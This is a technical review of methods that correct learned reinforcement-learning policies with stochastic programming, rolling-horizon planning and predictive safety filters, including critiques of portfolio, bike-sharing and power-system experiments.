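A blending weight that stays above zero is a more serious problem because the plan can break a constraint. Suppose the release may not exceed 3 units in either future, the policy still proposes 5, and the blending weight κ stays at 1/12. Both scenario answers settle at the limit of 3, but the plan is (1/12) × 5 + (11/12) × 3, or about 3.17. More rounds don't help, because every round mixes in the same forbidden proposal.

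The algorithm's stopping test would detect the problem if its threshold were below 0.17, since the scenario answers never get closer than 0.17 to the plan. But a planner that runs out of time and executes its latest plan would still exceed the cap. Lowering κ over successive rounds reduces the excess but doesn't remove it until κ is zero. In round 10 of the 1/(1 + i)² schedule, the policy's share is 1/121, which can still make the release 0.017 units too high. When all the scenarios share the same convex limits, the planner can instead execute the unblended average m from the last round, which always satisfies those limits.

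Ghosh and colleagues give a bound on the expected cost of a blended plan. It is at most the expected cost of the policy's proposal plus L·(1 − κ)·|m − a|, where L is the steepest rate at which any scenario's cost can change. In the first round of the dam example, the proposal of 5 has an expected cost of 5. If releases stay between 2 and 6, L is 8, so the bound is 5 + 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7. The bound is loose, since the blended plan's expected cost is about 4.56. It would also hold for a plan that broke the cap.

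### The portfolio experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In the first, an investor divides money each day between nine shares and a cash account that pays no interest. They trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They used daily S&P 500 data from 2009–2016 to train the policy and fit a model of price movements, and data from 2017–2018 to tune the policy's settings. The tests covered two periods of 30 working days in early 2019, with four sets of shares.

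On each test day, the planner drew 1,000 price scenarios from a log-normal distribution with the fitted parameters. Its tree had only two layers, with one node for the present and one for each scenario. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes determines the objective at α = 0.99, so the objective depended on only ten scenarios.

In the paper's main result, the corrected policy earned average returns 14% and 18% higher than the policy alone. These runs had no cash requirement, so they measure the planner's effect on returns and risk but not its ability to enforce a limit. The table below shows some of the results, averaged over the four sets of shares, with the first test period before the slash and the second after it. The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of volatility.

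| Strategy | Return (%) | Volatility (%) | Maximum daily drawdown (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 19.33 / 6.08 | 35.63 / 24.86 | 9.52 / 5.93 | 4.36 / 2.12 |
| Corrected policy, α = 0.95 | 22.47 / 7.44 | 40.29 / 29.10 | 10.46 / 7.41 | 4.44 / 2.22 |
| Corrected policy, α = 0.99 | 21.64 / 7.40 | 40.38 / 30.96 | 10.44 / 7.99 | 4.29 / 2.09 |
| Planner alone, α = 0.95 | 11.83 / 0.87 | 27.37 / 17.32 | 7.65 / 4.85 | 3.58 / 0.51 |
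| Planner alone, α = 0.99 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −0.54 / −3.78 |
| Equal weights, rebalanced | 12.08 / 1.38 | 17.16 / 12.50 | 5.26 / 3.77 | 5.68 / 0.97 |

Averaged over the two periods, the policy alone returned 12.7%, and the corrected versions returned 15.0% at α = 0.95 and 14.5% at α = 0.99. These are relative gains of 17.7% and 14.3%, though the paper's text gives them in the opposite order. The paper also labels the returns as annualised, but the other columns fit only if the returns are 30-day totals. A yearly return of 22.47% with a volatility of 40.29% would give a Sharpe ratio of about 0.56, but the paper reports 4.44.

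The extra return came with more risk. The corrected policy's volatility was 13 to 25 per cent higher than the unconstrained policy's, and its drawdowns were larger in both periods. This is surprising because the planner's objective is to reduce the worst losses. The corrected policy's Sharpe ratio was slightly better than the unconstrained policy's at α = 0.95 and slightly worse at α = 0.99. Ghosh and colleagues say their average Sharpe ratios are higher than every benchmark's, but at α = 0.95 the average is 3.33, almost the same as the equal-weight portfolio's, and at α = 0.99 it is lower.

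The results also fit poorly with the convergence theorem. A portfolio's one-step return is linear in the allocation, so the problem is convex. If κ falls to zero and the theorem holds, the corrected policy and the planner alone should reach equally good solutions to the same problem, apart from sampling differences. But at α = 0.99 the planner alone kept everything in cash, which can't lose value, while the corrected policy held shares and was more volatile than the uncorrected one. At α = 0.95 the corrected policy had exactly the same results as at α = 0, where the objective is the ordinary average.

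The policy's proposal must therefore have influenced the final allocation as well as the starting point. The shifted multipliers could explain this, especially as a small change to the objective of a linear problem can move the whole solution from cash into shares. Stopping before convergence could have a similar effect. Ghosh and colleagues say the policy leads the planner to a better solution "by reshaping the objective itself", which fits the shifted multipliers better than it fits their theorem. A run with re-centred multipliers would separate the two explanations, but they don't report one.

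The equal-weight portfolio gained value in both test periods, so neither included a general fall in the chosen shares. The CVaR objective is therefore untested in the conditions it is meant for. More encouragingly, a policy trained for only 0.5 million steps earned more with correction than the uncorrected policy did after 1.5 million.

### The cash requirement

A separate set of runs tested whether the planner could enforce a constraint. The investor had to keep enough cash to meet a requirement that grew each day by a random amount, with a mean of 2.5% of starting wealth and a standard deviation of 1%. After 30 days, the requirement would average 75% of starting wealth. The planner combined ten sampled requirements with its 1,000 price scenarios, for 10,000 scenarios in total.

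The baselines were two constrained-training methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues) and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. The Lagrangian version learned to avoid violations completely in training, but neither method came close to meeting the requirement in the tests. The planner met it, and so did a simple rule that adjusts the policy's allocation to reserve cash for the mean requirement plus three standard deviations. The rule held more cash than it needed and earned less than the planner. Ghosh and colleagues report returns only in plots, which show the planner also earning more than both baselines and even the unconstrained policy.

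The planner seems to have had a nearly perfect model of the daily requirement, which was the quantity that mattered for this constraint. The paper gives only one distribution for the requirement, so the test values apparently came from the same distribution as the planner's samples. The price model was several years old by the time of the tests, but its errors could not cause a shortfall on the day of the decision, because the investor's wealth at the start of the day is known and cash keeps its value.

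Ten samples are not many for enforcing a hard limit, even when they come from the right distribution. If the planner has to choose before it sees the day's requirement and holds just enough cash for the largest sample, a new draw has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding that amount. Over 30 days, this would cause about 2.7 shortfalls on average. The planner may have avoided some of these by seeing the day's requirement first or holding spare cash. The evidence for compliance is a plot of each strategy's average cash against the requirement, so individual portfolios could fall below the requirement even when the average is above it.

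### The bike-sharing experiment

The second problem is to redistribute 760 bikes among 95 stations, in a simulator built on data from Boston's Hubway system. The planner decides every half hour from 6 a.m. to noon, using 200 demand scenarios drawn from a normal distribution that Ghosh and colleagues fitted to 60 days of data. They tested the planner on three consecutive days, or 36 decisions. Each station has a minimum and maximum number of bikes that the planner may allocate to it.

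The corrected policy's cumulative reward was 11.3% higher than the unconstrained policy's when the planner minimised average cost, and 7.9% higher when it used CVaR at α = 0.99. With 200 scenarios, the worst 1% is only two scenarios, so the CVaR objective depends heavily on which ones the planner draws. Both constrained-training baselines had lower rewards, even after a million training episodes. Only the versions corrected by the planner stayed within the capacity limits in the tests.

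The capacity limits are the same in every scenario and don't depend on demand. A planner with a completely wrong demand forecast would still satisfy them, although it would send bikes to the wrong stations. The limits are also convex, so the planner can satisfy them without converging, as long as it no longer blends in the policy's proposal. The experiment therefore shows that checking explicit constraints at runtime is useful, but it can't show how well the transition model helps enforce them.

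Replacing the policy's proposal with the nearest allocation within the station limits might have achieved the same compliance with less computation, because it requires no scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues included a comparable rule in the portfolio experiment but not in this one, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in reward comes from simulating demand.

A blending weight that starts at 1/12 and falls over the rounds gave the best reward, higher than either the policy or the planner alone. The policy can matter because the bike problem isn't convex, so the starting point can determine which local optimum the algorithm finds. Nonconvexity also means that only the weaker, conditional theorem applies. Using more scenarios improved the reward too, but each addition helped less than the last, and the experimenters settled on 200.

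The reward penalises unmet demand and adds a somewhat odd repositioning cost of R·sin(πR), where R is the number of bikes that workers pick up or drop off at a station. As printed, this cost is zero for every whole number of bikes and negative between one and two. Unless the experiments used a rescaled R, a percentage gain in this reward is hard to translate into savings for a real operator.

Neither experiment tested a budget that has to last for many steps. With a two-layer tree, the planner plans only a short way ahead, so it can't predict that a permitted purchase today will leave too little money in two weeks. The policy might account for this, but it was trained without the constraint. Ghosh and colleagues describe the extra computing time as modest but don't report run times. A deadline of half an hour or a day is also long compared with those of most robots and software agents.

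### Later work

No replication of these experiments appears to have been published from 2023 to 2026, nor any direct successor to the method. Research on learning and stochastic programming has continued in other directions. *A deep reinforcement learning framework for solving two-stage stochastic programs* (2023) reverses the roles by training several agents to solve the stochastic program quickly. *Progressive hedging for multi-stage stochastic lot sizing problems with setup carry-over* lists reinforcement learning and progressive hedging as separate approaches to sequential decisions. Its literature review includes a 2023 method by Sarayloo and colleagues that combines progressive hedging with a learning-based search, but that method is for designing networks, not correcting a policy in operation.

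The workshop paper *Neural Decision Rule for Constrained Contextual Stochastic Optimization* still describes enforcing complex constraints on neural decision rules as a core challenge, and criticises existing approaches for the amount of computation they need and their lack of theoretical guarantees.

*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) is less closely related but has a useful experimental design. Its optimiser decides which power plants to run in each hour, and a learned policy speeds it up by supplying a starting schedule or by ruling out some plants in advance. The experiments compare the learned policies with a simple rule based on the plants' merit order, to test whether the speed-up requires a learned policy. Another control compares a policy trained to imitate the optimiser with one refined by reinforcement learning. Both rule out the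 same number of plant-hours, so the comparison tests the effect of which plant-hours they exclude rather than how many. Similar controls would suit neural-progressive hedging. Replacing the policy's proposal with equal portfolio weights, or with the previous allocation of bikes, while keeping the planner unchanged would measure how much the learned policy contributes.

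## How does rolling-horizon planning work, and what does it miss beyond the horizon?

Neural-progressive hedging replans after every action, which makes it a form of rolling-horizon planning. Scenario trees grow too quickly for the planner to cover the whole remaining run each time, so it covers a fixed number of stages and moves this window forward by one stage after each action. Anything outside the window has no effect on the decision unless the designer includes it another way.

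### The procedure

Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021), in *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, describe the following loop:

1. Observe the state and the current value of the uncertain quantity, such as this month's rain.
2. Build a stochastic program for the next τ stages, where τ is the forecast horizon. In the simplest version, everything after the last stage counts as zero.
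3. Solve the program and execute only the decision for the current stage.
4. Move forward one stage and start again from the new state.

With τ = 3, a dam operator plans January to March in January, then February to April in February.

Model predictive control follows the same loop and differs mainly in how it represents the future. Many predictive controllers plan for a single forecast or a bounded set of disturbances, while a stochastic program plans for weighted scenarios. In the dam example where errors in the wet scenario are penalized three times as heavily, a planner that uses the average forecast releases 4 units, and one that considers both scenarios releases 5.

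A common compromise is the two-stage program, which chooses one action for now and a separate later plan for each scenario. The later plans violate nonanticipativity because they assume that the whole future is revealed right after the first action. The planner never executes these plans, but it may choose a riskier first action because they overstate its ability to adapt later.

### What replanning can and cannot correct

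Replanning corrects for surprises the planner has observed. If a database lookup fails, the next plan starts from the actual balance and the evidence still missing. However, replanning can't recover money the agent has already spent.

Suppose an agent has 6 dollars for three periods. It can spend up to 3 dollars per period on optional purchases, which it makes as early as possible, and it must make a separate payment of 4 dollars in period 3. Its planning horizon covers only the current period and the next, so in period 1 it plans to spend 3 dollars in each and makes the first purchase. In period 2 the horizon includes the payment, but the agent has only 3 dollars left and can't make the payment even if it buys nothing more. The first plan led to this failure even though it satisfied every constraint within its horizon and nothing unexpected happened.

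The planner can avoid this by requiring that 4 dollars remain at the end of its horizon. It can then spend only 2 dollars across the first two periods. If it spends both dollars in period 1, it enters period 2 with 4 dollars and still has a permitted plan, which is to buy nothing and make the payment.

The planner with the reserve has recursive feasibility, which means that if a permitted plan exists now, one will also exist at every later step. The usual proof takes the current plan, removes the step just executed, and adds a new step at the end. The requirement at the end of the horizon has to guarantee that this new step exists. For a budget, the designer can calculate the reserve backwards from the end of the run. The amount needed on entering a period is the payment due in that period, plus the amount needed on entering the next one, minus any guaranteed income, with a minimum of zero.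 For physical systems, the equivalent of a reserve is a set of safe end states, which safety filters also use.

Whether a reserve is large enough depends on the information used to set it. If the payment could rise to 5 dollars, a reserve of 4 would not cover it, while a reserve of 5 would leave just 1 dollar for optional purchases. For a hard constraint, the reserve has to cover every payment the model allows, however unlikely.

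Most research on rolling horizons assumes this problem doesn't arise. Siddig and colleagues require relatively complete recourse, which means that after any sequence of permitted decisions, at least one permitted decision remains at the next stage. Their dam operator can always buy missing electricity at a high price. Similarly, if the agent could borrow the missing dollar at a cost of 10, it would face an expense instead of a dead end. Experiments of this kind measure the added expense of a short horizon, but they can't show how often it would lead to breaking a hard constraint.

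### How far ahead to look

Siddig and colleagues derive a bound for problems that continue indefinitely, with discounted costs and the same probabilities at every stage. If no stage costs more than κ in absolute value, the rolling-horizon policy costs at most 2γ^τ·κ/(1 − γ) more than the best policy, where γ is the discount factor and τ is the number of stages in the horizon. With κ = 10 dollars, the bound guarantees an excess of at most 1 dollar if the horizon is at least 117 stages for γ = 0.95, or 757 stages for γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that such long horizons defeat the purpose of the method. With γ = 1, the right setting for a money budget, the bound is infinite.

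Much shorter horizons worked well in their experiments. They tested 12 problems modelled on Brazil's power system, in which an operator combines hydroelectric plants with four thermal plants. Each test ran for 5,000 stages, with fixed horizons from 1 to 64 stages. With six hydro plants, a 1-stage horizon cost about 3.6 times as much as a 64-stage horizon, averaged over four problems. The extra cost fell to 27% at 4 stages, 12% at 8 and 4.3% at 16. A 64-stage horizon took about six times as much computing time as a 16-stage one. With one hydro plant, an 8-stage horizon came within 3.5% of the 64-stage cost.

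How far ahead a planner needs to look also depends on the situation. In one problem with three hydro plants and high demand, looking 2 stages ahead came within 0.04% of the benchmark, presumably because there was little reason to save water. Siddig and colleagues therefore tested a planner that chooses its horizon from the current water levels. To train it, they sampled 50 states and lengthened the horizon in each until the first decision stopped changing. The fitted rules generally used a longer horizon when the reservoirs were fuller. In nine of the 12 problems, this planner's cost and computing time were both between those of the fixed 8-stage and 16-stage planners.

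The test for whether the first decision has stopped changing compares the decisions from two horizons ten stages apart, so it would be unreliable for distant obligations. If the compulsory payment in the budget example fell in period 20, the agent would spend 3 dollars in period 1 with a horizon of either 1 or 11, and the test would wrongly indicate that looking one period ahead is enough. Siddig and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that every stage has the same costs and probabilities, which rules out a single large payment on a known date.

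### Standing in for the unseen future

A planner can include the rest of the run without modelling it in full. Siddig and colleagues describe, but don't test, two ways to simplify it. One fixes a single plan for the later stages instead of letting it adapt to new information. The other replaces the later uncertain quantities with their expected values. With either, the planner would account for a 4-dollar payment that is sure to fall due beyond the horizon. But if the payment falls due in only one run in ten, the second method counts it as 40 cents.

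Another option is a learned value function, which estimates the cost of continuing from each possible state at the horizon. The planner adds this estimate to the cost of its plan. Suppose each dollar of optional spending is worth 1 to the agent, and the learned function adds a penalty of 5 for every dollar by which the final balance falls short of 4. The planner then keeps the reserve. If the penalty is only 0.5 per dollar, buying more seems worthwhile, so the agent spends 3 dollars in period 1.

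Even an accurate value function can cause this. If the payment falls due in one run in ten, and each missing dollar then incurs a penalty of 5, the correct average penalty is 0.5 per dollar. The planner minimises its expected cost by spending the reserve, and then can't make the payment when it falls due. A value function trained on averages therefore can't replace a reserve when the constraint is hard.

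A planner can also simulate the learned policy's actions beyond the planning horizon and add up the costs, which is called a rollout. INTENT does something similar when it simulates the rest of an agent's plan. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a planner is guaranteed to improve on a known policy if it uses that policy's exact value, but not if it uses an arbitrary value estimate. Each step of lookahead multiplies the estimate's possible error by the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, about 60% of the error remains after ten steps, and with γ = 1 all of it can remain.

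A poor rollout policy can make the planner too cautious, but unlike a wrong value function, it can't make a dead end look safe. Suppose the planner chooses the spending for period 1 and the learned policy acts from then on. If the policy buys nothing in period 2, the simulation correctly shows that the agent can spend up to 2 dollars now. If the policy always spends 3 dollars in period 2, every simulation ends with a missed payment, and the planner rejects even permitted actions. A successful simulation is itself a permitted continuation, at least in the model, so the state it starts from isn't a dead end. This holds only if the simulation is long enough to reach the payment and covers every outcome the model allows.

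A model used to predict what happens after the planning horizon can omit important events. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) compares a value learned by reinforcement learning with a rollout based on a standard car-following rule. The rollout keeps the surrounding vehicles in their lanes, so it doesn't account for a car that cuts in front of the truck after the horizon.

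### A learned continuation value under a repair budget

*Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (Krame Kadurha, Zocca and Bhulai, 2026) combines a learned estimate of the future with a stochastic program for repairing power networks. At each of 14 stages, an operator decides which failed lines and generators to repair. Unserved demand costs 1,000 dollars per megawatt-hour. A neural network estimates the future benefit of each repair, and the planner repairs a component if that benefit exceeds the repair's cost. If the stage has a budget, the planner chooses the combination of repairs within that budget that has the highest total net benefit.

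Krame Kadurha and colleagues solved up to 120,000 simulated histories with every failure known in advance, then trained the network to reproduce the resulting repair decisions. The operator won't know future failures, so imitating those decisions perfectly would not guarantee the best policy.

They compared the result with five other methods, two of which are in the table below. One is a model predictive controller that plans three stages ahead, assigns no value to anything after that, and uses average failure rates. The other repairs every failed component it can afford. The table gives the average cost in millions of dollars over 500 simulated runs. "Low" and "high" are two levels of repair cost on the larger network.

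| Network | Budget per stage | Learned values | Three-stage controller | Repair everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus | None | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 14-bus, low | None | 2.27 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| 14-bus, high | None | 2.32 | 2.11 | 2.37 |
| 5-bus | Binding | 1.52 | 2.40 | 1.94 |
| 14-bus, low | Binding | 2.24 | 2.60 | 2.84 |
| 14-bus, high | Binding | 2.34 | 3.39 | 3.05 |

With a binding budget, the learned values reduced costs by 14 to 23 per cent compared with the next best method tested on the same runs. On the 5-bus network, which is small enough to solve exactly, the learned policy was within 2 per cent of the optimum with and without the budget.

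The larger network without a budget shows the effect of a poor estimate. At the lower repair cost, the learned policy cost about 17% more than the three-stage controller. It spent less than half as much on repairs as the repair-everything rule but left twice as much demand unserved, which suggests that its estimate of the value of repairs was too low. The paper proves that the policy is optimal if the future cost is exactly linear in the repair decisions and the learned coefficients are correct. It does not bound the loss if either condition fails.

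It isn't clear how much of the learned policy's gain under a budget came from planning further ahead. On the 14-bus network, the three-stage controller sampled repair schedules when more than seven components had failed, so it may have missed good ones. On the 5-bus network it checked every schedule and still did badly, but that may have been due as much to its use of average failure rates as to its short horizon. Adding the learned values to the same controller would have separated these effects. The learned policy took about 35 milliseconds for a 14-stage run on the 14-bus network, compared with 95 seconds for the controller.

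The repair budget applies to each stage separately, and unspent money doesn't carry over. The experiment therefore tests how well the planner chooses among repairs it can afford now, but not whether it saves money for later.

### Neural forecasts inside the horizon

A planner also depends on its forecast of the stages it can see. Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020), in *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts*, tested this on a factory that must decide what to produce before it knows demand. They compared DeepAR, a neural network that predicts a probability distribution, with a moving average and AR(1), which predicts each value from the one before. They fed each forecast into the same rolling-horizon planner, which received the latest sales before every decision, and measured how much more the resulting plan cost than one made with full knowledge of demand.

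On eight weeks of Walmart sales, with 50 groups of ten products, the extra cost was 9.0% with DeepAR, 10.0% with the moving average and 16.8% with AR(1). The moving average therefore achieved most of DeepAR's improvement over AR(1) without a neural network. DeepAR took about 12 hours to train, and the other methods took less than ten minutes.

The difference was much larger when the planner prepared for high demand by using the top of each forecast's 90% prediction interval. On 12 periods of sales from Favorita, a grocery chain, the extra cost was 32.7% with DeepAR, 142.7% with a logarithmic moving average and 150.7% with AR(1). The extra cost was lower with DeepAR because its intervals were narrower. But a narrow interval is only useful to a planner with hard constraints if demand stays inside it, and the cost comparison doesn't measure whether it does.

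In Walmart tests that covered only two weeks, DeepAR's forecasts fell too quickly after a sales peak, and it performed worse than the simpler methods. Wang and colleagues also tested two-stage planners with 9 or 15 scenarios, which improved on single-forecast planning for the Favorita data. For Walmart, however, a single DeepAR forecast sometimes gave better results than several scenarios from a weaker model.

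Some design choices favour DeepAR. For the Walmart tests, Wang and colleagues chose products for which the forecasting methods differed noticeably, and gave DeepAR the actual future temperatures and fuel prices. They also tested each policy on only one real sales history. Forecast errors could raise costs but could not make the problem infeasible, because the factory could always deliver late and pay a penalty.

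### How cost grows with forecast error

Dynamic regret measures how much more a planner spends than an ideal planner that knows the whole future, in the worst case. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, bound it for a run of T steps and a horizon of k:

regret ≤ O( √(T·E + λ²ᵏ·T²) + E ), where E = Σⱼ λʲ·P(j) for j = 0, …, k − 1

P(j) is the sum of squared errors in forecasts made j steps ahead. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly events lose influence on the current action as they get further in the future, so errors about the near future matter most.

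If every forecast is wrong by the same amount ρ, the bound on regret per step is roughly ρ/√(1 − λ) + λᵏ + ρ²/(1 − λ), up to constant factors, where k is the number of steps in the horizon. For small errors, the bound grows roughly linearly with ρ. A longer horizon reduces only the λᵏ term. With λ = 0.8, going from 10 to 20 steps reduces that term from about 0.11 to 0.01, but the two forecast-error terms don't change.

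*Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021) shows that, in linear systems with perfect forecasts, a horizon proportional to the logarithm of the number of time steps, T, is enough for the total regret to vanish as T grows. With imperfect forecasts, a longer horizon can increase regret. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) derives a bound that favours a short horizon when forecast errors are large. Simulations in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) showed the same pattern. At the highest error level, regret was lowest with a horizon of 20 steps, and it fluctuated and rose as the horizon grew from 30 to 100, though these results are averages of only five runs. *When expectation fails* (2026) proves that when a controller's commands are sometimes lost at random, a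 longer horizon does not guarantee a lower planned cost.

For linear systems without constraints, the bound of Lin and colleagues allows errors of any size in forecasts of outside disturbances, but it requires errors in the model of how actions change the state to be small. If those model errors are large, the controller may not keep the system stable.

Lin and colleagues extend the bound to nonlinear systems with constraints, again only for small errors. The planner's target end state must also be close to the one the ideal planner would reach, which is generally unknown. Even then, the theorem bounds only the cost. Lin and colleagues leave to future work the guarantee that a plan satisfying the constraints will still exist at the next step (recursive feasibility).

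## When should a safety filter overrule the learned policy?

A safety filter replaces the policy's proposed action if taking it would leave no safe way to continue, and otherwise lets it through. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. When the wall is 30 m away, the filter can let the policy hold that speed. If the car is still moving at 10 m/s when the wall is 9 m away, it hasn't broken any constraint, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter must overrule the policy while there is still room to stop, but intervening much earlier would restrict the policy for no benefit.

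*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a predictive safety filter that makes this check by planning. At each step, an optimiser searches for a plan that ends in a set of states where a known backup controller keeps the system safe, and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The filter then executes that first action. The proposed actions could come from any policy, or even from a human driver.

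### The optimisation problem

Let â be the policy's proposal, sᵢ and aᵢ the state and action planned for i steps ahead, f the transition model and N the horizon. The filter chooses the actions a₀ to a_N₋₁ to

minimise ‖a₀ − â‖

subject to the constraints in the table, for i = 0, …, N − 1. This simplest version assumes that the model is exact wherever the plan goes.

| Constraint | Meaning | In the car example |
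|---|---|---|
| s₀ = current state | The plan starts from the observed state | The measured distance and speed |
| sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ) | Each state follows from the last one | Braking for 0.1 s at 5 m/s² removes 0.5 m/s |
| sᵢ ∈ S, aᵢ ∈ A | Every state and action is within its limits | No contact with the wall, no braking above 5 m/s² |
| (sᵢ, aᵢ) ∈ C | The plan stays where the model is accurate | Only speeds that the brake tests covered |
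| s_N ∈ T | The plan ends in the safe end set | The car has stopped |

If the proposal can start such a plan, the minimum distance is zero and the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, so the car covers 1 m per step. With 11 m left, the car can hold its speed for one more step and still stop in time. With 10.5 m left, it can't, so the closest permitted action is to brake at about 2.5 m/s² for one step. The car then has exactly its stopping distance left and must brake fully.

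Only the end set accounts for what happens after the plan ends. Without it, the filter would accept a plan that ends 1 m from the wall at full speed. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) gives two examples of suitable end sets: the neighbourhood of a stable steady state, and a possibly conservative set of states for which engineers already have a safe controller. For the car, that safe controller only has to hold the brake.

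The horizon has to be long enough for the plan to reach the end set. Holding 10 m/s for one step and then stopping takes 21 steps. With a horizon of ten steps, the filter would keep the car below 5 m/s even on an empty road, because it couldn't plan a complete stop from a higher speed. A short horizon therefore makes a filter with an end set too cautious, whereas it made the rolling-horizon planner exceed its budget.

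### When the next optimisation fails

Suppose the filter finds a full-length plan of N steps, executes its first action, a₀, and then finds no full-length plan at the next step. Because the model is exact, the system is now in the planned state s₁, and the remaining actions still satisfy every constraint and lead to the end set in N − 1 steps. At least one plan of N − 1 steps therefore exists, and the filter can look for one that starts closer to the policy's new proposal. If the filter keeps finding no full-length plan, it shortens the horizon by one step each time. Once the horizon reaches zero, the system is in the end set and the backup controller takes over.

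This argument needs a first plan to build on. If someone switches the filter on 9 m from the wall, it can't help.

The full-length problem can fail even with an exact model, because the system may have to leave the end set again to stay safe. For example, an aircraft at the entrance to a holding pattern is safe if its autopilot can fly the loop, but it leaves the entrance a moment later. If the end set contains only the entrance, there may be no plan that arrives there in exactly N steps. Including the whole loop lets the aircraft stay in the set, so the filter has recursive feasibility. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, prove safety for both kinds of end set in linear systems.

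The old plan also helps when a deadline is short, because the linear version of the safety filter stores its last successful plan and can follow it without solving a new problem.

### Changing little or optimising everything

A model predictive controller that had the same constraints but minimised travel time and discomfort would probably slow the car gently from much further away. The filter does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard, because its objective measures only how far its action is from the policy's proposal. Wabersich and Zeilinger accept this and argue that a filter is generally easier to find than an optimal policy because it only has to keep the system safe, not control it well.

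Keeping the change small also preserves what the policy has learned about events beyond the planning horizon. Neural-progressive hedging can replace a safe proposal because its model predicts a lower cost for another action, so an error in the predicted cost can make a good policy worse. A safety filter changes the proposal only if it finds no safe plan that starts with the proposed action.

However, the filter doesn't correct actions that are safe but wasteful. If its end set were the 4-dollar reserve from the rolling-horizon example, it would protect the later payment but let the agent spend its other 2 dollars on something useless.

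### Leaving room for model error

Now suppose the brakes may achieve only 4 m/s². The car then needs 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop. A filter designed for 5 m/s² would not brake fully until the car was 10 m from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. To prevent this, the filter has to act 2.5 m earlier. This margin grows with speed. At 20 m/s, the two stopping distances are 40 m and 50 m, so the filter has to act 10 m earlier.

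Constraint tightening is the general form of this margin. The filter still plans with its best estimate of the model, but it applies stricter limits to states further ahead, where prediction errors can be larger. Wabersich and Zeilinger write each limit as a quantity that may not exceed 1, then lower it to 1 − εᵢ at step i, where

εᵢ = ε · (1 − (√ρ)ⁱ) / (1 − √ρ).

The designer chooses ε, the tightening at the first step. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback can correct a deviation from the plan. Faster correction means a smaller ρ and less tightening, because the filter observes the real state at every step and doesn't have to plan for uncorrected errors.

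One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The end set covered low-speed states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, where the backup controller applied no torque. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the formula reduces the limits by about 38% at the end of the 20-step plan, so each plan had to finish within about 19 degrees of the bottom instead of 30. A 58-step plan would have no permitted end states, so a longer horizon isn't always better. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of operation, the pendulum reached the top without breaking a limit. The learning algorithm broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

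According to the paper's theorem, for every amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate some level of model error. If the error stays below that level with a given probability and the first problem has a solution, the system respects its constraints for the whole run with at least that probability. The theorem doesn't give a number for the tolerable error, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it by simulating many systems drawn from the model's distribution and reducing the permitted error until every run stays within the constraints. The practical guarantee therefore depends on how well that distribution represents the real system.

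The linear version's error bound comes from measurements. In a mass-spring example, Wabersich and Zeilinger used a model whose parameters were wrong by 20%. They compared its predictions with 600 measurements from the true system and fitted a tube, a region around the planned path that should contain the real path. They give a probability of 0.97 that the tube is valid for all disturbances, but the sampling result behind this figure still allows a small fraction of disturbances to violate the tube's condition. The safety theorem assumes that the tube covers every disturbance, so the fitted tube provides a weaker guarantee. On a real machine, engineers would also have to collect the measurements before the filter could protect it.

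In the same example, the end set started small and grew as states from successful plans were added. After 115 steps, it covered a significant part of the state space. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) also updates the model during operation.

The actual model error can still exceed the bound and leave the filter without a plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. The system may exceed its limits on the way, so this method doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

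### Neural networks as the transition model

Neural networks can model more complex systems than the regression used for the pendulum, but the filter needs an estimate of where their predictions are reliable. Without one, the optimiser may choose a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of networks to provide this estimate. Each network predicts the average next state and the amount of random noise around it. Disagreement between the networks suggests that they were trained on too little data from similar situations.

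For each planned state and action, the filter calculates certainty by dividing the noise variance by the total variance, which is the noise variance plus the variance from disagreement. If the noise variance is 4, the certainty is 4/5 = 0.8 when disagreement adds 1, and 4/16 = 0.25 when it adds 12. The filter accepts only plans whose certainty stays above a threshold. It also calculates an error region around each planned state that should contain every state the system could actually reach.

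Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the error regions are large enough if, wherever certainty is high, the networks don't underestimate the noise and their average predictions have negligible error. The method also assumes a backup controller that already keeps the system safe near its starting states, and it uses data from that controller to train the first model. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, all 100,000 runs stayed inside the predicted regions, but the calculation used smoothness constants that engineers often don't know.

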